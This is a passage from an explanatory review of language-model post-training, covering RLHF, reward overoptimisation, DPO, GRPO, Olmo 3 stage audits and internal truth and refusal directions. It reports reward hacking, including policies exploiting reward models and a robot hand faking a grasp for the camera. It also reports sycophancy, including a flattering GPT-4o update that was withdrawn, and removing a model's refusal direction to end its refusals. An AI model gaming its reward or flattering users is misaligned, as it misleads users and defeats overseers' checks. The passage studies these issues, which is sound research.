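The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results changed little. Contractors who had produced no training data gave similar judgments.

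Some of the gains were in truthfulness, not just taste. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that includes many about popular misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 gave answers rated both true and informative 25% of the time. This rose to 27% after training on demonstrations and to 69% after reinforcement learning, which produced InstructGPT. However, models trained for the purpose rated these answers, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

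Other problems improved little or not at all. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction it produced no less, and it did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

### The alignment tax

Training for human preferences made the model worse at some things it could do before. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. These are scores for the 175-billion-weight models with solved examples in the prompt, where PPO is the version without the pretraining term:

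| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (arithmetic on a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a story's ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text repaired most of the damage without lowering contractors' ratings much. The repair looks less complete when the prompt has no examples, where GPT-3 scores 27.5 on DROP and the repaired model scores 15.2. The model trained on demonstrations alone scores 15.8, so most of the loss on DROP happened before reinforcement learning began.

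Strengthening the KL penalty on the smallest model did not fully restore performance on DROP and SQuADv2, even with β raised to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and the original GPT-3 as the reference. It also sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty only compares the models on answers to customers' prompts, so it can't protect skills that those prompts don't require. Pretraining text exercises a much wider range of skills, but training on it took a lot of data, with eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer.

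### Pushing the score too far

A policy trained for long enough will produce answers that the reward model rates more highly than people do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have had to provide too many labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold reward.

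The small model's score kept going up. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fits the formula

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward develops like this:

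| KL divergence in nats | 1 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 64 | 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0.07 |

Training past 20 nats undoes the improvement, and by 144 nats the policy is hardly better than it was at the start. The developer could not detect this from the reward model's scores.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is noise. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error that varies just as much, an answer that scores 2 above average has an expected true reward only 1 above average. With noise alone, selecting harder would still help, but at half the rate the scores suggest. The second cause, which explains the decline, is that the policy moves towards answers unlike any in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length at lengths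 nobody judged. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to requests that called for short ones.

Larger reward models and those trained on more data withstood more optimization, though models of any size were nearly useless when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy improved less but didn't exploit the reward model any faster.

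Gao and colleagues found that changing β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, altered how far the policy moved from its starting point but not the gold reward at any given distance. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, which fits poorly with the usual account of what it does. It also raised the small reward model's score at a given distance without raising the gold reward. The researchers warn that these results may depend on their settings.

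How far is too far also depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the attainable improvement grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows. Moving further than about ln M nats gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so on this formula, 500 times as much data buys only about 40% more improvement.

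They tested the part of the law about data, using a 70-billion-weight model to supply the gold rewards. The square root of ln M fitted the results far better than M or its square root, though for the smallest reward model it was indistinguishable from ln M. The fit remained good when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. But the experiments used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates π\*. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues checked the results against human judges.

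One remedy is to pause training and collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers. If a and b stay the same from round to round, splitting the distance d into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the gold reward. In the example above, reaching the same distance in two rounds instead of one would raise the peak from 1.79 to 3.03. Gao and colleagues expect this relationship to break down after some number of rounds, but they didn't test it.

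Another remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward for answers whose scores vary widely between them. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a cautious reward that subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the score. Suppose three reward models give one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.3, 3.5 and 4.0. The second has the higher average, 2.6 against 2.0, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to 0.96 and the first to 1.92. This method catches errors peculiar to one model, but if all three learned from labellers who favour long answers, they will all score long answers too highly and the subtraction will not correct the error.

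### When people reward the wrong thing

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward was correct by definition, but labels from real people can be wrong. Gao and colleagues recall an early project in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball by comparing videos, and the hand learned to appear to grasp the ball when seen from the camera's angle. Training against a reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would have produced the same result.

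Sycophancy is the best-known case in assistants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. In existing human comparisons, they found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake above a correct one. Optimising against such a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, but not all.

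This problem has since appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had released the update after good results in automated tests and user trials, even though a few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

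A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because the reward accurately recorded what users clicked on. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy directly before future releases. Those tests would not cover other habits that people unintentionally reward, which would need their own.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the best policy can also be used in reverse to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal, relative to a reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses this to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

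The rearranged formula was r(y) = β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it drops out:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β [ ln( π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) ) − ln( π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ) ]

The DPO loss for one comparison is −ln σ of this difference, as it is for a reward model. Developers compute it from a fixed set of comparisons, using two models, the policy and the reference. They don't need to sample answers during training or use a value function.

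The three-answer example shows that the two routes agree. If β = 1 and a labeller chose answer 2 over answer 1, the difference starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69, because the policy initially equals the reference. At the optimum from the table, the probability of answer 2 has risen from 0.3 to 0.38 and that of answer 1 has fallen from 0.6 to 0.28. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.23 and −0.77. They differ by 1, which is the gap between the two answers' rewards, recovered from the policy alone.

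The loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose answer 2, the preferred one, drops from 0.3 to 0.2 and answer 1 from 0.6 to 0.1. The difference is now 1.39 and the loss has fallen to 0.22. Answer 3, which wasn't part of the comparison, now has a probability of 0.7. With PPO, the policy would soon generate answer 3 and the reward model would score it, but training on a fixed dataset doesn't provide this correction.

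Another weakness appears when labellers are unanimous. If labellers choose an answer with probability q, the fitted reward gap is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 4.6 for q = 0.99, 6.9 for q = 0.999 and infinite for q = 1. No KL penalty can offset an infinite reward. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a more general objective from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that lets the developer choose a different function of q. Using q itself keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A reward model fitted to unanimous labels has the same problem in principle, but developers usually stop training it after one pass through the data.

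DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and then fall in quality as the policy moves away from the reference, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. DPO has no explicit reward model, so the imperfect measure being optimised is the reward implied by the policy itself.

Liu, Shi and Sun favour a separate reward model when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences may be wrong, and DPO when the policy can represent the preferences well. These conditions are hard to check in advance. DPO is attractive in practice because a small team can run it with little more setup than instruction fine-tuning requires.

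### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by checking the answer and giving a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. STaR's filter was an early version of this idea, and the model was trained only on the answers that passed.

DeepSeek's researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024 and used it to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO does without PPO's value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the software judges each by comparison with the others:

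Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − average of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in answer i gets the advantage Aᵢ, and the update uses clipping as in PPO. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training also makes the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so the update reinforces rare successes more strongly. The method works with any reward, including one from a reward model, but it suits checks especially well because sampling several attempts at a problem is easy.

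If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight wrong in 92% of groups. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore see the main difficulty of verifiable rewards as finding enough successes to learn from, whereas the difficulty in RLHF is noisy and conflicting judgments.

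A program that checks a final answer doesn't reward flattery or length. But like STaR's filter, it can pass faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer, and a set of tests may pass code that fails on other inputs. Such checks also measure very little of what people want from an assistant. A correct proof can be unreadable, and they can't be used to test whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

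### What still rests on human preferences

Verifiable rewards have taken over much of the training for mathematics and code, but Liu, Shi and Sun regard them as a complement to RLHF. They think preferences are still needed for helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

The share of post-training in 2025 and 2026 that relies on human preferences is hard to estimate. Companies that guard their preference data have little reason to publish how much of it they use. The estimate would also depend on what is counted, because a developer could use 90% of its reinforcement learning computation on problems with checkable answers and still have preferences determine nearly everything about how the assistant talks to people.

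The word "human" has also become less exact. When a model makes the comparisons, people influence the process by writing the model's principles or rubrics and checking a sample of the results. Liu, Shi and Sun report that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

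## Measuring what each stage changed

Contractors preferred the outputs of each InstructGPT stage to those of the stage before it, but their ratings don't show what a stage changed or why. A higher rating could come from more correct answers, a friendlier tone or longer text. Each stage also introduced new data and a new training method, and either could have caused the improvement.

Researchers can learn more by auditing the pipeline, which means taking a checkpoint from the end of every stage, giving all the checkpoints the same prompts, and scoring the answers in the same way. The decoding settings also have to match. With the three tokens from the first section, whose raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, two draws give the same token 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 77% of the time at 0.5. A researcher who sampled the earlier checkpoint at 1 and the later one at 0.5 would conclude that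 training had made the model more repetitive, even if the weights were identical.

Comparing a model before and after a stage shows what changed. To find out whether the data or the method caused the change, researchers need extra training runs that vary one and hold the other fixed. Two datasets and two methods require four runs from the same starting model. This is expensive for a large model, so audits often have to compare stages that differ in several ways.

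### Olmo 3's training data

Outsiders can audit only the stages whose checkpoints a developer has released. The Allen Institute for AI released all of them for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, along with the data and code. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three lines of models that go back to the same base model:

- Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
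- Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but started from the fine-tuned version of Think instead of the base model.
- Olmo 3 RL-Zero skipped the first two stages, and its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

These are the data for the first two stages of the 7-billion-weight Think model, grouped by kind of request:

| Kind of request | Fine-tuning examples | DPO pairs |
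|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 40,646 |
| Programming | 669,354 | 23,384 |
| Chat and precise instructions | 448,769 | 65,314 |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 4,078 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 11,881 |
| Other | 5,271 | 54,697 |
| Total | 2,268,468 | 200,000 |

InstructGPT's contractors wrote about 13,000 demonstrations, whereas here two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the answers. The developers kept a program only if it passed tests that GPT-4.1 had written, and an answer to a precise instruction only if software confirmed that it followed the instruction. Many problems appear up to 16 times with different solutions, so the largest dataset has about 753,000 examples but only around 50,000 different problems.

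To choose the training mixture, Ettinger and colleagues used the same method to train one model on 100,000 reasoning examples and others on those examples plus up to 100,000 of another kind. Adding instructions with checkable constraints raised accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether models follow such instructions, from 35.7% to 70.4%. It left the score on a mathematics test unchanged and lowered the score on a programming test from 35.4% to 25.0%.

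The DPO stage allows a rough comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. Nobody compared the two answers, since the developers assumed that the larger model's would usually be better. Fine-tuning Think further on Qwen3-32B's answers made it worse, but using that model's answers in DPO pairs improved it. The data were not quite the same, because DPO also used the weak answers, but the result suggests that a model can still learn from the contrast between stronger and weaker answers after imitating the stronger ones has stopped helping.

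*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage used about 105,000 prompts and no KL penalty. Rewards came from automatic checks where possible and otherwise from a language model judge.

Olmo 3's base model had already seen some of this kind of material. After pretraining it on 5.9 trillion tokens, its developers trained it on another 100 billion that deliberately included instructions and chains of reasoning. During this phase, the smaller model's average score on mathematics rose from 23.5 to 59.8. An audit that starts from the finished base model misses this entire gain, though much of it may have come from mathematical text.

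### Scores after each stage

Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-weight Think model after each stage. They released one version after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and another, Olmo 3.1, after 2,300:

| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
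| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

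DPO raised the score on general requests (AlpacaEval) by 9.5 points and on programming by 6.1, but lowered both scores for precise instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score slightly further. It also raised both scores for precise instructions, doubling the one on IFBench, but lowered AlpacaEval to where it had been after fine-tuning. A model judges AlpacaEval by comparing whole answers, while software checks whether answers follow precise instructions, so a stage can easily raise one score while lowering the other, which an average over all the tests would hide.

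Some of the smaller differences are noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models and found a standard deviation of 0.25 points for MATH, 0.88 for IFEval and 1.24 for AlpacaEval. The standard deviation of the difference between two single results is √2 times larger, or about 1.25 points for IFEval. DPO's 3.3-point drop on IFEval is therefore probably real, and the 7-billion-weight model also lost 2 points. The rise on MATH from one stage to the next is too small to interpret. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the developers used the same tests to choose among candidate checkpoints.

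The gain from a stage also depends on the stages before it. Reinforcement learning improved the Think model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning, so the difference between two neighbouring columns doesn't measure what a method would contribute elsewhere.

The table has no column for the base model, so it can't show what fine-tuning changed. Karouzos and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight models on the word problems in GSM8K. The base model solved 56%, the fine-tuned Think model 92% and the final one 93%. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the gain on this fairly easy test. The RL-Zero models, which weren't trained on the demonstrations, solved between 50% and 61%.

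### Style or ability

Despite a jump from 56% to 92%, the base model may already have had the ability and rarely used it. Zhou and colleagues took this view in their LIMA paper. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people. LIMA performed well after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which supported the hypothesis indirectly.

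Lin and colleagues, who created the URIAL prompt, directly compared the next-token probabilities of a base model and its tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat. The tuned model answered 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

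The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "cannot" and the "Thank" in "Thank you for asking". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and its size were already the base model's first choices. Differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues found similar results for two other pairs of models and concluded that tuning mainly changes style.

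The percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use, because the base model is always continuing the tuned model's text. Without that text, it would soon write something different. If the two models agreed independently at each position with probability 0.777, they would first disagree at the fourth or fifth token on average, and probably sooner, since disagreements are more common early on. A base model that doesn't open with "Thank you for asking" may go on to write another question.

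Ranks also don't measure how likely a token is. Suppose that at 20 positions in a row, the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.4 and the tuned model gives the same token 0.95. All 20 positions count as unchanged. But if we sample at a temperature of 1, the tuned model writes this sequence 36% of the time, and the base model writes it about once in 90 million attempts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that temperature strongly affected the quality of a base model's answers but hardly affected that of a tuned model's.

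Finally, the count gives every token the same weight, even though one wrong digit can ruin a calculation in which every other token agrees. Rank statistics are good evidence that a base model can plausibly continue an assistant's answer, but much weaker evidence that it could have produced a correct answer.

### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the hypothesis by limiting what training could change. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h, and the output layer W turns h into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model and trained only an addition to the output layer, ΔW:

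scores = (W + ΔW) h

They adjusted ΔW to bring the base model's probabilities closer to those of its tuned version, using the same kind of KL loss as context distillation. The modified model can choose different words, but everything it computes about the text before that point stays the same. Chen and colleagues define whatever it gains in this way as superficial knowledge. These are their results for Llama 2, in percent:

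| Model | Word problems solved | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B tuned | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| 13B tuned | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

Changing the output layer was enough to remove the harmful answers. Across both models, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. The rest of those gains required changes to earlier layers, at least with this method.

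One of the test problems asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model just added the three prices per dozen and answered $203. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the three costs as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their total as $894. The tuned model wrote the same three costs and the correct total, $694. Even when given the tuned model's correct working, the base model assigned a higher probability to 8 than to 6 as the first digit of the total.

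The new output layer led the model to open with "To find the total cost" and go through the problem in steps. As with chain-of-thought prompting, each written step made the next one easier, so this change of style helped the model solve more problems. Some of the 58% is therefore a real gain in ability, but it can't be cleanly separated from the change of style that produced it.

The percentage also depends on what counts as superficial. The output layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama model has more than a hundred million weights, so it can learn more than a few polite phrases. If we counted only what the URIAL prompt achieves, the superficial share of the gain in mathematics would be 6% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger. For training on LIMA's examples, the shares would be 11% and 19%. That training also raised the share of harmful answers from 66% to 84% in the smaller model and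 from 80% to 82% in the larger.

The results for Olmo 3 suggest a narrower version of the hypothesis. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each GSM8K problem from the base model and the tuned ones. Each model produced at least one correct answer for 94% to 97% of the problems. For these problems, post-training mainly made the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. This may not hold for harder problems, and the base model's training had already included chains of reasoning before post-training began.

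### How much variety each stage removed

A model becomes more reliable by giving fewer kinds of answer. In theory, reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty should reduce variety the most, since the best policy gives the top-scoring answer nearly every time. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to find where variety was lost, using 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to story writing.

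They sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the same settings for every checkpoint, and removed any chain of reasoning so that only the final answers counted. A separate language model then turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Vectors of answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The semantic diversity of K answers is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs:

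D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here eᵢ is the vector of answer i, and 16 answers make 120 pairs. The base model's average diversity was 0.32. These are the changes at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
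| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons or rewards. Reinforcement learning then restored a little of it, and removed only 7% of the variety when applied directly to the base model. This is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general for the loss, but Olmo 3's rewards came largely from automatic checks. The experiment doesn't cover reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences, as in InstructGPT.

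Instruct's 38% loss reflects two rounds of fine-tuning. The model started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and its own fine-tuning restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because Think learned from the answers of two teacher models and Instruct from a wider range of sources. But Instruct's examples also contained different kinds of task and no chains of reasoning, and the model had trained for longer. To isolate the effect of the teachers, researchers would have to fine-tune the same base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and from many in another. Karouzos and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

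DPO also affected the two lines differently. It removed 23% of the original variety in Instruct but only 4% in Think, probably because Think had little variety left by then. Both lines ended with nearly the same amount of variety, so broader data may delay the loss without preventing it.

The loss of diversity is hard to notice in the wording. In story writing, a measure of variety in words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for Think or Instruct. An automated judge still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety in this task but won only about half of the comparisons. A tuned model is therefore better for getting one good story, but may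 not be better for getting a range of ideas.

Writing out the reasoning might itself lead a model to the same answer each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty chain of reasoning so that Think had to answer immediately. They report that this restored variety on none of the tasks. Their own figures support this for mathematics, programming and open questions, but not for summaries:

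| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |

Removing the reasoning also made the news summaries much worse, so at least some of their added variety probably comes from poor summaries. Even so, the weights can't be the only cause of the lost variety if removing the reasoning changes it this much.

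### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Suppose that any two correct answers to a problem are 0.1 apart in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), and that every other pair is 0.4 apart. A model with 8 correct answers out of 16 has 28 pairs of correct answers and 92 other pairs, so its diversity, the average distance between pairs, is (28 × 0.1 + 92 × 0.4)/120 = 0.33. A model with 15 correct answers has 105 correct pairs and 15 others, which gives 0.14. Diversity has fallen by more than half, but the correct answers differ from each other as much as before.

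Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks where software can check the answer. They measured diversity among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If the first figure drops by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, they count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and the rest as the removal of errors. The share of real narrowing was about 83% for precise instructions and 57% to 64% for mathematics. It was 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another.

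Correct answers to mathematics problems varied little even in the base model, where they contained the equivalent of 1.7 distinct answers. The tuned models' correct answers contained 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the six tasks. But this loss of variety reduces the benefit of sampling more than once. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, and the base model with voting was still less accurate than a single answer from Think.

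A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. An RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both solved about 49% of the algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. The effect was similar in programming. Instruct solved fewer HumanEval problems than Think on the first attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but more with 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). A developer who can test every program automatically might therefore do better with Instruct.

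Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, because a model's most common answer was often the popular misconception.

### Use of context and the range of views

Fine-tuning on instructions also teaches a model when to rely on a document in its prompt. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, studied this by giving models passages that contradict well-known facts. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the model answers "Rome", it has used the passage instead of its memory. Another dataset contained claims for the models to check against realistic evidence.

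The researchers asked which features of a passage predict whether a model will follow it. They paired every passage the model followed with every passage it ignored, then calculated AUROC, the fraction of pairs in which the followed passage has the higher value for a given feature. Suppose a model follows passages of 200, 300 and 600 characters and ignores passages of 400 and 800. The followed passage is longer in only one of the six pairs, so the AUROC for length is 0.17. A value of 0.5 would mean length made no difference, and lower values mean the model tends to follow shorter passages.

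During fine-tuning, Llama and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion weights all became more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. In the one model the researchers tested throughout training, accuracy did not rise as these preferences grew. This matters when an assistant searches documents, because the right answer may be in a long, awkward passage that shares few words with the question. Goyal and colleagues, whose 2025 paper *Context-Parametric Inversion* supplied one of the datasets, had already argued that instruction fine-tuning may not make models rely more on their context.

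DPO returned the preferences of Llama-3.2-1B roughly to where they had been before fine-tuning, but strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for passages worded like the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues found a likely reason in the comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen answers overlapped with the question by 0.031 more than the rejected ones in the larger model's data, and by 0.008 more in the smaller model's. They recommend balancing such features between chosen and rejected answers. But the two models also differ in size and fine-tuning data, and the pattern was less consistent on the claim-checking dataset, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

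Post-training can also shift a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) traces values through post-training, and Wangsajaya and colleagues cite it as evidence that instruction fine-tuning plays the dominant role in shaping behaviour. In a related result from the diversity study, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, a dataset that includes questions on which people's values differ.

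That figure doesn't show which views disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers agreed or contradicted each other. A score above 1 means more contradiction than agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become much more alike in general meaning but still contradicted each other about as often as they agreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

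### Truth and refusal inside the model

All these audits compare what models write. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares what happens inside them, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each layer of a model represents the text it reads as a long vector. The researchers collected these vectors for simple true statements and false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones. This gave them a direction associated with truth, which they could add to the model's internal state to make it label a false statement as true.

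This direction hardly changed in post-training. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction separated true statements from false ones in the tuned Llama about as well as the tuned model's own direction did, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points. It also worked almost equally well for changing the tuned model's answers. The positions and layers where the models drew on a fact were nearly the same before and after training, although the tuned models had developed some new representations of the facts.

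Refusal was different. Du and colleagues found its direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, and then either removed it from the model's internal state or added it. These are the percentages of requests that the fully tuned Llama refused:

| Requests and intervention | No intervention | Tuned model's own direction | Fine-tuned model's direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
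| Harmful, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |
| Harmless, direction added | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

Removing the tuned model's own direction almost eliminated its refusals, while removing the base model's direction had very little effect. Post-training had apparently replaced whatever led the base model to refuse 21% of harmful requests. The replacement was less complete after fine-tuning alone. Adding the base model's direction still made the fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless requests, though removing it had no effect on refusals of harmful requests.

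This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer is enough to stop harmful answers. The two studies used different generations of Llama, but both results could hold for the same model. Changing the last layer can produce refusals even if ordinary post-training produces them differently, and in Llama 3.1 post-training also altered earlier layers. Refusal in the tuned model therefore isn't superficial just because a simple change can imitate it.

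The evidence for a stable truth direction is also limited, because the statements were short and unambiguous and the models only had to label them true or false. A model can represent a statement as false and still repeat it to a user, for example because raters rewarded agreement.

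## How far the model can be controlled after each stage

The first section described four tests of control: whether a model follows explicit constraints, ranks conflicting instructions by their source, behaves the same way under pressure and after further training, and departs from its defaults when a user asks. A stage of training can improve a model's results on one test and worsen them on another.

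### Explicit constraints

A program can check whether an answer follows an instruction such as "Write your answer in two paragraphs or less" by splitting the answer at blank lines and counting the pieces. IFEval, which supplied several scores in the previous section, works this way. Google researchers released it in 2023 with about 500 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint, such as word limits and required keywords. The results are easy to reproduce because nobody has to judge whether an answer complied. But the program checks only the constraint, so a two-paragraph answer would pass even if it made no sense.

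Requests often combine several constraints, which makes failure more likely. If a model meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five about 77% of the time.

High scores may also reflect familiarity with IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. The Allen Institute for AI therefore built IFBench in 2025 from 58 other constraints. Its Olmo 3.1 model scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval, so part of the skill at following instructions seems tied to the constraints that developers usually train on.

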